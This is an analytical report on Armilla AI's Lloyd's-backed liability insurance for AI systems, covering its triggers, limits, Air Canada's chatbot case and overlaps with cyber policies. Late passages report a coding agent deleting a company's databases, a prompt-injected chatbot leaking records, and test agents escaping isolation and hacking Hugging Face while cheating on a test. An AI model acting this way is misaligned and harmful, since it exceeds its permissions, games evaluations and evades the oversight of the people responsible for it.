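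This backing is particularly important for a surplus-lines policy because US state guaranty funds, which pay some claims when a licensed insurer fails, generally don't cover such policies.

Rating agencies think Lloyd's is very likely to meet its obligations. *Half Year Results 2026* from Lloyd's lists ratings of A+ from AM Best and AA- from S&P Global, Fitch and Kroll. It also reports a market-wide solvency ratio of 199%, about twice the capital regulators require. Armilla's product page, *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance*, shows separate AM Best assessments for the company's backers: "Superior" for Chaucer and "Excellent" for AXIS and Convex. For any share of the policy written at Lloyd's, the market's rating is more useful than the insurer's own, because it reflects the common funds as well as the individual insurer.

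A high rating measures the insurers' ability to pay, but they may still reject a retailer's claim if they decide that the chatbot performed no worse than the policy allowed. The Central Fund would not cover the rejected claim, because it exists to pay valid claims that a member cannot afford. The retailer would have to negotiate, complain or go to court. The Lloyd's market had £48.4 billion of total capital in the middle of 2026, so a buyer of a $25 million policy has more reason to worry about the wording than about an insurer becoming insolvent.

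### What Armilla stands to gain and lose

Insurers delegate to a firm like Armilla because it has expertise they lack. Few underwriters, for example, know how to test a chatbot. The insurers then depend on the judgement of a managing general agent (MGA), which selects and prices risks but doesn't carry the losses itself.

MGAs usually earn a percentage of the premiums they bring in. An MGA that collected $10 million in a year and kept 20% would earn $2 million, whether claims came to $3 million or $15 million. It would therefore have a reason to accept risky customers, at least until the insurers noticed. Insurers can reduce this incentive by tying part of the commission to profit. If the same MGA kept 10% of premiums, plus 20% of whatever remained after claims and that first commission, it would earn $2.2 million if claims were $3 million and $1 million if they were $15 million. But liability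 claims can take years to arrive, so insurers that share profits too early may reward an MGA for business that later loses money.

Lloyd's does not require profit-related commission. Its *Delegated Underwriting Guidance* asks managing agents to ensure that any such scheme rewards sustainable results. It also recommends setting pricing rules and "referral triggers", which send certain cases back to the insurer for a decision. For example, an insurer might want to approve every policy above $10 million itself. Lloyd's suggests considering growth in stages for new or innovative coverholders.

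These checks are advisory, and Armilla's contract may contain all of them or very few. Lloyd's does require every binder to include terms on reporting and termination, and managing agents must monitor coverholders throughout the contract and act on serious failures. Managing agents remain accountable for the results even though the coverholder chose the customers. Lloyd's also expects them to use the findings of audits, in which reviewers can check whether a coverholder followed its instructions.

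The insurers' strongest check on Armilla may be their freedom to withdraw. Armilla depends on their capital, and a run of bad losses could lead them to end the binder. That should make Armilla careful, whatever its commission terms. The insurers' freedom to withdraw also creates a risk for customers. A software vendor that has promised a client it will carry AI insurance for three years could find at its next renewal that the insurers have cut the limit or withdrawn.

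Armilla's record with these insurers is still short. They raised the limit nine months after launch, too soon for many liability claims to have been resolved, so the increase is evidence of their confidence more than of good results.

Unusually, Chaucer is also an investor in Armilla. Torys lists it and Greenlight Re among the participants in the 2024 seed round, though the size of Chaucer's stake is not public. Chaucer benefits as a shareholder when Armilla grows, but as leader of the binder it also has to judge whether Armilla is growing too fast. Its share of the losses should discourage it from judging too leniently. If it carried even 20% of a $25 million policy, one full payout would cost it $5 million, more than Armilla raised in that round. Still, a company that sponsored, funded and helped design a business may be slow to see its faults. Lloyd's recommends independent or peer reviews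 partly to counter this kind of familiarity.

AXIS and Convex are not on Torys's list of Armilla's investors, so their decision to join is better evidence than an investor's that Armilla can persuade outsiders it selects risks well. How much better depends on their shares of each policy, which nobody has published. An insurer with 5% of a $25 million policy has $1.25 million at stake, which a large group could afford to risk just to learn about a new market.

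## What the policy covers and what triggers a payment

Armilla does not appear to have published the wording of its liability policy. It describes the policy on its website and in announcements and interviews, but warns on the site that these descriptions "do not amend, modify, or supplement any actual policy". If a customer's contract covers less than the product page describes, the contract will normally prevail.

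### The six covers

Armilla AI lists six kinds of cover on its product page. Each requires someone outside the insured company to make a claim or a regulator to open an investigation.

Model error coverage is the broadest. It covers financial loss that a system's mistakes cause other people or businesses, so it would apply to claims from the shoppers whom the retailer's chatbot misled. Armilla also gives the example of a lender whose loan model starts to misclassify applicants after its input data shifts. A partner bank loses money on the resulting approvals and claims it from the lender. The insurers would pay the bank's claim, but not the lender's losses on bad loans it had kept.

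Model output cover applies to harm caused by the content itself, such as defamation, breach of confidentiality or disclosure of a trade secret. For example, a consultancy's AI research assistant might copy one client's unpublished prices into a report for a competitor. The first client could sue for the business it lost, and the insurers would pay the client's damages and the consultancy's legal costs.

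The third cover is for mistakes by AI agents, including wrong decisions, misuse of tools, and errors in deciding when to refer a matter to a person (Armilla, 2026). In the example on Armilla's product page, a procurement firm's agent places orders with the wrong suppliers, and the firm's clients claim their extra costs. If the agent paid $55 each for 1,000 valves that the right supplier sold for $40, the client's claim would be $15,000.

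Armilla also covers privacy losses that happen without a security breach. For example, a bank's chatbot might answer a mortgage question with another customer's balance. That other customer could bring a claim against the bank, and a privacy regulator might investigate. Armilla's *AI Errors Just Cost You $1M. Are You Covered?* (2025) says it is unclear whether cyber policies cover such leaks.

The property damage cover applies when an AI system damages someone else's property and the owner makes a claim. For example, if a cold-storage company used an AI system to control its freezers and the system let a customer's fish thaw, the customer would claim the value of the fish. The cover would not pay to replace the company's own compressor if the same fault burned it out.

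None of the six covers mentions bodily injury, although the "traditional General Liability coverages" that Armilla added in January may include it. A company whose AI could hurt someone should check whether the policy covers bodily injury before relying on it to replace coverage lost to an ISO exclusion.

The sixth cover, for regulatory violations, pays defence costs and some fines when a regulator investigates an AI system's underperformance. For example, a financial regulator might investigate a lender whose model had started rejecting creditworthy applicants.

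### A fall from 95% to 85%

The trigger of an insurance policy is the event that must happen before the insurers owe anything. Armilla AI said at launch that it had built a new kind of trigger, based on AI applications underperforming. It gave the Financial Times the example of a chatbot whose share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. Ramakrishnan said Armilla assesses how likely a model is to degrade and will then "compensate if the models degrade".

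If that chatbot answers 10,000 questions a month, its wrong answers rise from 500 to 1,500. The drop in accuracy alone does not entitle the retailer to a payment, so if no customer makes a claim, the insurers pay nothing, however much the retailer spends on repairs. If 40 shoppers claim $5,000 each, the total is $200,000, and after the $100,000 deductible used earlier, the insurers would pay the remaining $100,000.

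Armilla's website now describes the trigger in more contractual terms. The procurement firm's agent is "scheduled with an order-accuracy Model Metric", which means the policy lists the agent and sets a performance measure for it. The clients' claims arise after the agent falls below that measure. If the metric required 97% of orders to go to the right supplier, an agent that sent 93% correctly would be underperforming. Armilla tests the system and chooses its metric as part of underwriting.

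This trigger differs from negligence, the usual basis for a claim under an errors and omissions policy. A court judges negligence by comparing a company's conduct with that of a reasonably careful company, while an insurer applying a Model Metric compares the system's results with an agreed figure. A vendor that tested its chatbot every week and followed the usual advice might still miss its metric, and Armilla's policy could then pay without proof that the vendor had been careless. Armilla made a similar point when it launched Vanguard AI with Chaucer, saying that AI errors can cause harm even without negligence.

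Armilla has also said that companies need protection "regardless of fault". The policy's trigger does not depend on fault, but a customer who sues still needs a legal basis for the claim, often negligence. The procurement firm's clients might avoid having to prove negligence by suing for breach of contract, if the firm had promised to use particular suppliers.

### One wrong answer at Air Canada

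The Air Canada case shows how far legal responsibility can differ from underperformance. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt consulted the airline's chatbot on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applying after travel.

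Moffatt booked two flights and applied for the reduction on 17 November. The following February an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

The tribunal treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts. Moffatt had to show that:

- Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care;
- what it told the customer was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
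- it had made the statement negligently;
- the customer had reasonably relied on it;
- the customer had suffered a loss as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another.

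Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that would have cost C$979.48 at the bereavement rate, including taxes and charges. The tribunal awarded the difference of C$650.88 as damages, plus C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

Rivers did not need to know how often the chatbot was right, and Air Canada told him nothing about how it worked. For Armilla's insurers, the chatbot's accuracy could decide the claim. If it had answered 99% of questions correctly against an expected 98%, Air Canada would still have owed Moffatt the money but, on the account Armilla gave the Financial Times, could not have recovered it from the insurers. If accuracy had fallen to 85%, the claim could have qualified, subject to the deductible. If Moffatt had followed the link and read the correct rule before booking, Air Canada would have had nothing to claim, however badly the chatbot was performing.

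The decision is a limited guide to other cases. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls it an incremental development of earlier law on companies' liability for their automated tools. The claim was small, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but didn't give the tribunal a copy, so a company that supplied its terms might have more success with that defence.

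### When a system meets its metric

In a hypothetical, more expensive version of the Air Canada problem, an equipment distributor insures a chatbot with an accuracy metric of 95%, and the chatbot answers 97% of questions correctly. But it wrongly tells a factory that a pump can handle a solvent that dissolves the pump's seals. The factory has to stop production and claims $3 million from the distributor.

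According to the Financial Times's description, the insurers would not pay, because this chatbot performed better than promised. Other descriptions of the policy are broader. Armilla's launch announcement said underperformance included a failure to "perform as intended" and "critical errors" that lead to damages. Insurance Journal reported that the policy would cover "deviations from expected AI behaviour", which might describe the pump answer. In January, Armilla listed hallucination, inaccuracies and drift alongside "measurable underperformance", with an "or" before the last item. Read literally, that list would cover an inaccurate answer from a chatbot that met its metric.

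The narrower reading has better support because it comes from a direct account of what would not trigger a payment, and the procurement example is consistent with it. But the Financial Times published that account eight months before Armilla widened the policy, and Armilla may have relaxed the condition since. A distributor would need to see the contract to know which reading applies.

Armilla has criticised other insurers' policies for a similar gap. In its March 2025 article, it warned that a model "may perform as intended and still experience performance failures", and that existing policies might not cover the resulting losses. If every claim under Armilla's own policy requires a missed metric, that policy might not cover the distributor's losses either.

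An average accuracy score counts all mistakes equally, which is part of the difficulty. A wrong opening time and a wrong chemical rating each count as one error, though only the wrong rating can shut a factory. The distributor could ask for a separate metric for safety questions, which would make a missed target more likely to coincide with an expensive claim.

Accuracy is an even worse test for privacy. A chatbot that reveals a customer's records in one of 50,000 conversations has still protected privacy in 99.998% of them, and no plausible accuracy metric would register the leak. The privacy cover probably needs its own trigger, or a metric designed for leaks, to be much use.

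Several other answers also depend on wording that Armilla has not published:

- Must a system miss its metric before any of the six covers applies, or only some of them?
- Once a chatbot has fallen from 95% to 85%, do the insurers pay for all 1,500 monthly errors that lead to claims, or only for the extra 1,000? They could argue that a third of the errors would have happened anyway.
- Do the insurers pay for lawyers while they are still deciding whether the system underperformed? Armilla's product page refers to "agreed defense costs", which suggests that the policyholder needs their consent before spending the money.
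- Who decides whether the system underperformed, and can the policyholder challenge the decision?

On its sales page for vendors, Armilla AI advises companies to ask whether their existing policy defines how "caused by AI" is decided or leaves the insurer to decide when a claim arrives. The same question applies to Armilla's own policy, because the Financial Times reported that the cover would apply if "the insurer judged" that the AI had performed below initial expectations. The insurer would have a financial interest in that judgment, so a buyer would want the policy to set out the test, the data and a way to resolve disputes.

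### How much "all-risks" includes

In January, Armilla called its policy "all-risks", a term insurers normally use for a policy that covers every cause of loss except those it excludes. A named-perils policy covers only the causes it lists. The difference matters most when something unexpected happens, because under an all-risks policy the insurer generally has to show that an exclusion applies, while under a named-perils policy the customer has to show that a listed cause produced the loss.

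Armilla's list of six covers may not be complete, although it looks more like named perils. The company introduced the list in January with the word "including" and calls the same six "sample coverage areas" on another page, so a harm missing from the list might still be covered.

The policy's schedule of systems is a clearer restriction. If the policy covers only the systems it lists, a retailer that insures its customer chatbot has no cover when an employee uses a different chatbot to write a defamatory email. Armilla's limit of up to $5 million per model also suggests that it insures identified systems. A company that uses dozens of AI tools could have an "all-risks" policy that covers only two of them.

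The references to underperformance are harder to interpret because they are inconsistent. On Armilla's page of sample coverage areas, five of the six areas, all except privacy, depend on the system underperforming. On the main product page, only coverage for property damage and regulatory violations does. In the January announcement, the word appears once, as one of several possible causes of model error. These may be different summaries of the same contract, or Armilla may have changed the terms without updating every page.

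"All-risks" probably means Armilla covers many kinds of harm from the systems it insures. If most claims require underperformance, the policy is not all-risks in the usual sense. The phrase did not appear on Armilla's main product page in late November.

### Triggers that don't need a lawsuit

Armilla's older product, the performance warranty, has a simpler trigger. A broker's sample term sheet, One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty* (2024), describes the warranty in more detail than Armilla has published about the liability policy. The insured is the company that buys an AI model from a vendor. If the vendor's service doesn't meet the performance and fairness metrics in Armilla's assessment, the buyer notifies the vendor, allows time for a repair, and then asks Armilla for reimbursement.

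The buyer doesn't need to be sued to recover money and pays no deductible. However, the limit is the annual cost of the model, so a company that pays $200,000 a year for a loan model could recover no more than that, even if bad decisions cost it $2 million. The premium would be 3% to 5% of the subscription, or $6,000 to $10,000, and the assessment would cost another $10,000 to $20,000. Several buyers of the same model could share one assessment.

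The policy excludes much of what a buyer might expect it to cover, including cyberattacks, hosting failures, uses outside the vendor's terms, and changes by the vendor that alter the model's performance. It also excludes cases where the buyer uses data that is "missing, inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading" relative to the data Armilla evaluated. This exclusion could affect the lender in Armilla's liability example, whose model failed after its input data shifted. Data about new kinds of applicants is not necessarily inaccurate, but the lender might have to argue that it wasn't.

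The term sheet also appears to contradict itself. It guarantees that the vendor's service will perform as assessed, but a line in the exclusions limits Armilla's warranty to the effectiveness and accuracy of its own verification work. If that exclusion applied, a buyer might have to show that Armilla had tested the model badly. The term sheet is a 2024 sample with terms subject to change, so current contracts may be clearer. The liability policy may have quite different exclusions, but the sample shows that a list of what is covered can leave out important limits.

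Armilla still sells the warranty. Armilla (2025) announced one for MKIII's loan decision model, and *AI Insurance Tailored to Your Needs* describes the warranty as paying compensation if the model's accuracy falls below verified thresholds. The same page mentions missed "business outcomes" as a possible trigger, so some warranties may now cover more than the technical metrics in the 2024 sample.

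Munich Re's aiSure comes in several forms. The form closest to Armilla's warranty is for vendors that guarantee their AI's performance to customers. If the AI falls short, Munich Re covers what the vendor owes under the guarantee. Vendors may need separate cover for this because, according to Armilla's *AI Insurance*, technology E&O policies often exclude performance promises made in contracts.

A guarantee can be strict enough that a single mistake triggers a payment. Munich Re gives the example of a vendor that guarantees its model will catch every fraudulent transaction. If the model misses one, Munich Re pays the resulting loss. Barkr, another Munich Re client, uses AI to value luxury goods that serve as collateral for loans, and pays the difference if a valuation is wrong. Both arrangements cover an expensive error even if the model is accurate on average, which a Model Metric might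 not. A vendor can also guarantee average performance, but then the buyer has the same problem as the distributor.

Mosaic Insurance also sells aiSure cover of up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars, according to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*. Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, told The Royal Gazette that the threshold depended on the model and the vendor's guarantee.

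| | Armilla liability policy | Armilla warranty (2024 sample) | aiSure performance guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must happen | An insured system underperforms and a third party claims | The AI product misses its assessed metrics | The AI product misses the vendor's guarantee |
| Whose loss it covers | The third party's, plus defence costs | The buyer's, up to the cost of the product | The vendor's customer's |
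| Maximum payment | US$5 million per model, US$25 million in total | One year's cost of the product | Set by contract; up to €15 million through Mosaic |

Another form of aiSure covers the policyholder's own losses. Munich Re's example is a carmaker whose AI quality control starts passing too many substandard cars. The carmaker could recover its losses without waiting for a customer to sue. A third form covers lawsuits, such as discrimination claims over AI hiring tools, and is the closest to Armilla's liability policy. Munich Re's advertised claim that its AI insurance needs "no legal liability element" almost certainly doesn't apply to this third form, because it pays for legal liability.

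Munich Re's *aiSure* recommends this kind of insurance for frequent, small losses that add up. A retailer worried about thousands of slightly wrong prices might prefer it. Armilla's policy is a better fit for one very large lawsuit, provided its trigger is met.

### Fines, and the laws behind them

Armilla promised in January to cover "insurable fines", but its product page now lists only "fines". The missing word matters because an insurer cannot lawfully pay every fine. Whether it can pay a particular one depends on the law that governs the policy and on what the company did. Courts in many places refuse to enforce insurance against penalties for deliberate or criminal conduct, since a company that could pass the penalty to an insurer would have less reason to obey the law. Some places allow insurance of fines for honest mistakes, while others forbid it for whole classes of penalty. Leung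 and colleagues treat the absence of intentional wrongdoing as one of six conditions that make a risk insurable.

Legal costs are usually easier to insure than fines. If a lender with a $100,000 deductible spends $400,000 defending itself and then receives a $1 million fine that insurers cannot legally pay, the policy would pay $300,000 and the lender would pay the other $1.1 million. Buyers should value this cover mainly as insurance for legal costs, unless a lawyer confirms that the fines they fear are insurable.

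Armilla names two laws in connection with this cover, the Colorado AI Act and the EU AI Act. Colorado repealed its act on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before it was due to start, and Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) confirms that the original law will never take effect. Armilla still named it on its product page in late November. No company can be fined under it, but because Armilla uses the word "including", the policy could also cover the law that replaced it.

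The replacement, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027 to automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans and insurance. Companies must tell people when they use such tools and explain an adverse decision within 30 days, and people can ask for a human review. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI could delay the law.

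A lender with a perfectly accurate model could still break these rules by forgetting to send the explanations. Armilla's cover would probably not help, because Armilla describes it as cover for investigations into AI underperformance.

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new law. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The companies most exposed to a penalty may therefore have the weakest case for insuring it.

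People can still sue for discrimination under Colorado's other laws, with liability divided according to fault. The new law also voids contract terms that would shift a company's liability for its own discrimination to its AI vendor or customer. A lender that had relied on its vendor to take on this liability may have more reason to buy insurance for applicants' claims, though not for fines.

The EU AI Act remains in force, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed some of its main duties. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates the changes to 27 July 2026. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*.

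Some duties already apply. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems on the market before August. As in Colorado, a provider could break this rule even if all its system's answers were correct.

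The EU's accuracy requirements for high-risk systems are the rules closest to Armilla's idea of underperformance, and they are among the postponed duties. A one-year policy bought in early December 2026 would expire just as the first of those duties took effect.

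## How the $25 million limit works alongside other policies

In late November 2026, Armilla AI's product page listed maximum cover of US$25 million in aggregate for each policyholder and US$5 million for each model. An aggregate limit is the most the insurers will pay for all claims in one policy period, usually a year. The per-model limit caps how much of that total they will pay for any one AI system. A company with a single insured chatbot therefore has at most $5 million of cover.

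In its January announcement, Armilla mentioned only the limit of $25 million "per organization". It may have left out an existing per-model limit or added one later. Anyone who bought a policy in the spring should check the contract, since the website may not describe that policy.

### A $7.2 million lawsuit

A hypothetical retailer has the full $5 million of cover for its chatbot, with a $250,000 deductible. Customers sue over the chatbot's answers, and the retailer spends $1.2 million on its defence before settling for $6 million, a total of $7.2 million. If defence costs count towards the limit, the insurers pay $5 million and the retailer pays the other $2.2 million, including the deductible.

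If defence costs did not count toward the limit, the insurers would pay them on top of the $5 million. The retailer's share would fall to between $1 million and $1.25 million, depending on whether the deductible came off the settlement or the legal bills. In Armilla's example of a chatbot lawsuit, the insurers pay "agreed defense costs, above the deductible and within the limit". This suggests that legal bills use up the limit, but an illustration is not proof. The difference is about $1 million in this case, so it is worth asking the broker.

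Because defence costs reduce the limit, they also affect how the retailer defends a claim. If it went to trial and spent $3 million on its defence, only $2.25 million of the limit would remain for the judgment. The insurers have less to lose from a trial, since they pay no more than $5 million whatever the outcome. Courts in many US states deal with this by making an insurer pay the whole judgment if it unreasonably refused to settle within the limit.

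### How many models it takes to reach $25 million

A company with three insured models could collect at most $15 million. It would need five insured models to collect $25 million, and all five would have to produce large claims in the same policy period. A company with eight could still collect no more than $25 million.

The definition of "model" could change a policyholder's cover by millions of dollars. A bank might build a mortgage chatbot, a hiring tool and a research assistant on the same foundation model, the general-purpose system underneath. The bank would have $5 million of cover if the insurers counted the foundation model, but $15 million if they counted the three products. Armilla lists systems and gives them their own performance measures, which supports the higher figure. If an agent uses one model to read orders and another to choose suppliers, its owner might argue that a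 single bad order draws on two limits.

Insurers usually sell E&O policies on a claims-made basis, so the policy in force when the claim is made is the one that pays. Armilla does not seem to have said publicly whether its policy works this way. If it does, a retailer sued in March 2027 because its chatbot misled shoppers in autumn 2026 would rely on its 2027 policy. That policy might have a retroactive date, which would exclude claims over conduct before that date.

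In an interview for *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026), David Halbreich, a Reed Smith lawyer who helps companies recover money from insurers, describes how two such policies can both exclude the same claim. This often happens after a merger. If a larger company buys a chatbot vendor on 1 July, the vendor will normally extend its old policy to accept late claims, and the buyer will arrange a new policy for conduct after the sale. A lawsuit over wrong answers given between April and September involves both periods. The old policy may exclude any claim that involves conduct after the sale, while the new one may exclude conduct before it. Halbreich advises reading the two policies together before the deal closes and getting one insurer to agree in writing to cover such claims.

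### Which policy pays first

Armilla calls its policy "primary" and says it pays ahead of traditional policies. A primary policy pays from the first dollar above the deductible, and excess policies pay once its limit is used up. In the $7.2 million lawsuit, a $5 million excess policy above Armilla's could have paid $1.95 million of the retailer's share, leaving the retailer to pay only the deductible. The retailer would first have had to find an insurer willing to sell that policy without an AI exclusion.

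Two primary policies may also cover the same loss. For example, a software vendor might have $5 million of cover from Armilla and $3 million under a technology E&O policy when a client claims $2 million because the software's AI produced wrong figures. Most liability policies have an "other insurance" clause for this situation. If the E&O policy's clause makes it excess whenever other insurance exists, Armilla's insurers pay first. If both policies are primary, the insurers may pay $1 million each, or split the loss in proportion to their limits, with Armilla's insurers paying $1.25 million and the E&O insurer $750,000. When each clause makes its own policy excess over the other, US courts usually ignore both clauses and split the loss.

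Armilla alone cannot decide which policy pays first, because the E&O insurer owes only what its own contract requires. The vendor should eventually get its $2 million, but a dispute between the two insurers may delay payment.

Using Armilla's policy first would leave the $3 million E&O limit intact for mistakes unrelated to AI. A separate limit can also help when an existing policy covers AI, because that cover may be small. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) gives the example of a $5 million cyber programme with a limit of only $500,000 for an AI claim.

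### Vanguard AI

Chaucer and Armilla designed their Vanguard AI package, launched in February 2026, to sort out these overlaps in advance. Chaucer's policy covers data breaches, ransomware, system outages, failures of technology services, and business interruption (income lost while systems are down). Armilla's policy covers wrong outputs, underperforming models and the actions of AI agents, but Armilla AI says it applies only "where no cyber event has occurred".

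The AI liability policy has a limit of at least $25 million, and the cyber policy has a separate $10 million limit, according to Mixides (2026), in *Chaucer and Armilla AI introduce Vanguard AI*. The companies' announcement has "$10 million in Cyber and limits", which seems to be missing a word, so the $10 million may also include technology E&O.

A customer cannot combine a $25 million AI limit and a $10 million cyber limit to cover a single $35 million loss. If a ransomware attack cost a customer $14 million, at least $4 million would be uninsured, even if the customer had never made an AI claim. The separation also prevents a chatbot lawsuit from using up the cyber limit. Piers Tuggey, Chaucer's head of cyber, gave the insurer's reason for the separation, which was that he worried AI losses would distort policies Chaucer had never priced for them.

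Some incidents involve both kinds of failure. An attacker might plant hidden instructions in a message to a retailer's chatbot, which then discloses 20,000 customer records and promises other shoppers refunds. Under Vanguard's rules, the insurers can allocate such claims "by harm". If the privacy claims came to $3 million and the refund claims to $1 million, the natural split would be $3 million to Chaucer's policy and $1 million to Armilla's, less a deductible on each.

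Chaucer and Armilla have not published the rules, and their summary can be read in ways that give other results. A cyber event has occurred in this example, so on a strict reading Armilla's policy would pay nothing. That is probably not the intention, since there would then be nothing to allocate. Mixides describes the division slightly differently, as following "the source of harm". Both harms began with the attacker, so under that approach the cyber policy could have to pay the whole $4 million.

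Chaucer is both the cyber insurer and an underwriter of Armilla's policy, which should make a long dispute less likely. But AXIS and Convex also back Armilla's policy, and they would want clear rules about which losses Chaucer can move onto it.

Other insurers doubt that AI needs separate treatment. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* calls AI a "multiplier of existing insured perils". In Chubb's view, a chatbot that leaks personal information has caused a cyber or privacy incident, and a model that gives wrong advice may have caused an ordinary E&O loss. QBE, another large insurer, also treats an AI-related event under its cyber policy if the event leads to a conventional cyber incident, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026).

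Each company classifies AI losses in a way that suits the policies it sells. A customer who buys both cyber and AI insurance may be covered twice when a chatbot leaks data, which is wasteful but safe. The customer risks having no cover if the cyber insurer treats the leak as an AI failure and the AI insurer treats it as a cyber event.

### Four losses from AXA XL

On 23 September 2026 the insurer AXA XL and the security consultancy S-RM published a report called *Building Resilient AI*. It has four examples of AI losses that would involve different policies, but does not name the policy for each, as Hinton (2026), in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, points out. Comparing the examples with Armilla's six covers, and with what other policies usually cover, gives these rough matches:

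| Loss | Other policy most likely to pay | Armilla's listed covers |
|---|---|---|
| A deepfake tricks an employee into paying a fraudster | Crime, or cyber with cover for fraudulent transfers | None, because the company has lost its own money |
| An AI-related data breach | Cyber, especially if somebody broke in | Privacy cover, if the AI disclosed the data without a break-in |
| A defective output causes someone else a loss | Technology E&O, unless it excludes AI | Model error cover, if the trigger is met |
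| A critical AI provider has an outage | Cyber that includes outages at suppliers | None for the company's lost income |

Armilla's policy is a good match for the defective output and possibly for the data breach. A company that bought it instead of cyber insurance would have serious gaps in its coverage. Business interruption is commonly the largest part of a cyber claim, according to Claims Journal, and Armilla's listed coverages do not include it.

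The engineering firm Arup lost $25.6 million when fraudsters used deepfakes of its staff to obtain payments. The loss was close to Armilla's maximum, but none of Armilla's listed covers would apply to a loss like this, because the fraudsters' AI worked as they intended and Arup itself was the victim. Salangsang says the Arup fraud is exactly what some new cyber endorsements aim to cover.

Some losses may fall outside both cyber and liability policies. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases and backups of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds. No attacker was involved, and the agent used a valid access token that had too many permissions. Salangsang warns that cyber policies often assume an intruder and may not cover such an event. A liability policy would not pay to rebuild PocketOS's own data, although one like Armilla's might cover claims from the company's customers.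 Cyber insurers have begun to fill some of this gap. Beazley's September endorsements deal with shutdown costs and regulatory risks from AI misuse, according to a summary in Intelligent Insurer's *AI poses existential risk for enterprise organisations*.

Ramakrishnan accepts that cyber policies will cover some of what agents do. "The harder cases are where there is no conventional attacker," he told Reuters in an article that Claims Journal carried. In one of the article's examples, a company gives an agent access to its network to fix security flaws. The agent instead exploits a flaw, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data.

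Deciding which policy applies also requires evidence that many companies do not keep. Joani Green of S-RM said in the AXA XL report that "traditional logs may not be enough" to reconstruct an AI incident. A retailer whose chatbot leaked customer records would need the prompts, the responses and a list of the tools the chatbot used. Without them, it might be unable to show whether an outsider had manipulated the chatbot, and each insurer could argue that the other should pay.

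### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Nothing suggests that Armilla insured either company, but the incident is a good test of the boundary between cyber and AI insurance.

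OpenAI called the intrusion an "unprecedented cyber incident". Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum instead placed it under "automated decision failure", alongside Air Canada's chatbot, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, which presents the risk-modelling firm CyberCube's framework for insurers. They chose that category because an agent acted on its own while trying to cheat on a test. They also argue that AI blurs the line between malicious and accidental acts, a distinction that matters in cyber policies.

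A company in Hugging Face's position would most obviously claim on a cyber policy, because the event looks much like any other hack. But insurers are still working out whether an autonomous AI system counts as an attacker under their existing definitions, according to Claims Journal.

The company that runs the agents has a harder claim to make. If a software firm with the Vanguard package has an insured agent that breaks into a supplier's servers, the supplier might demand $4 million for the investigation and repairs. Armilla's policy covers agent mistakes, but only where no cyber event has occurred, and the supplier has had one. Allocating the claim by type of harm also points towards Chaucer's cyber policy. Yet cyber liability cover is mainly for failures of the policyholder's own security, and nobody broke into the software firm. Which policy applies may depend on whether "cyber event"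 means an event on the policyholder's systems or on anyone's.

Armilla's trigger could also cause problems. An agent that discovers an unknown vulnerability may be doing very well at its assigned task, so a measure of task success would not show anything wrong. An experimental model in a laboratory might not be on the policy's list of systems.

The intrusion caused no reported damage, but it led to a large lawsuit. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Bonta alleges that the company misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which he calls a public nuisance. He describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026) and as one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that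 the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices at issue. Liability insurance is unlikely to cover either, because the cost of running a business more safely is not compensation to a third party, and many US courts do not let insurers reimburse profits that a company had no right to keep. Defence costs are more likely to be covered, but Armilla's regulatory cover is for investigations into underperformance, so a company facing a similar suit would have to argue that an agent underperforms when it ignores its instructions.

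The word "knowingly" would also matter to an insurer, because California law bars insurance for a policyholder's wilful acts. The claim that the attack was foreseeable is less of an obstacle to coverage. Many insured accidents are foreseeable, and companies buy liability insurance partly because they may fail to prevent them.

### How $25 million compares with known losses

Armilla's $25 million limit is well above the 15 million, in euros or dollars, that Mosaic offers with Munich Re's aiSure. But a company with one AI system might get a higher limit from Mosaic, because Armilla covers at most $5 million per model. The comparison is loose because the two products cover different kinds of loss. AIUC, another rival, launched with $15 million in seed funding (Fortune, 2025), which is not a policy limit.

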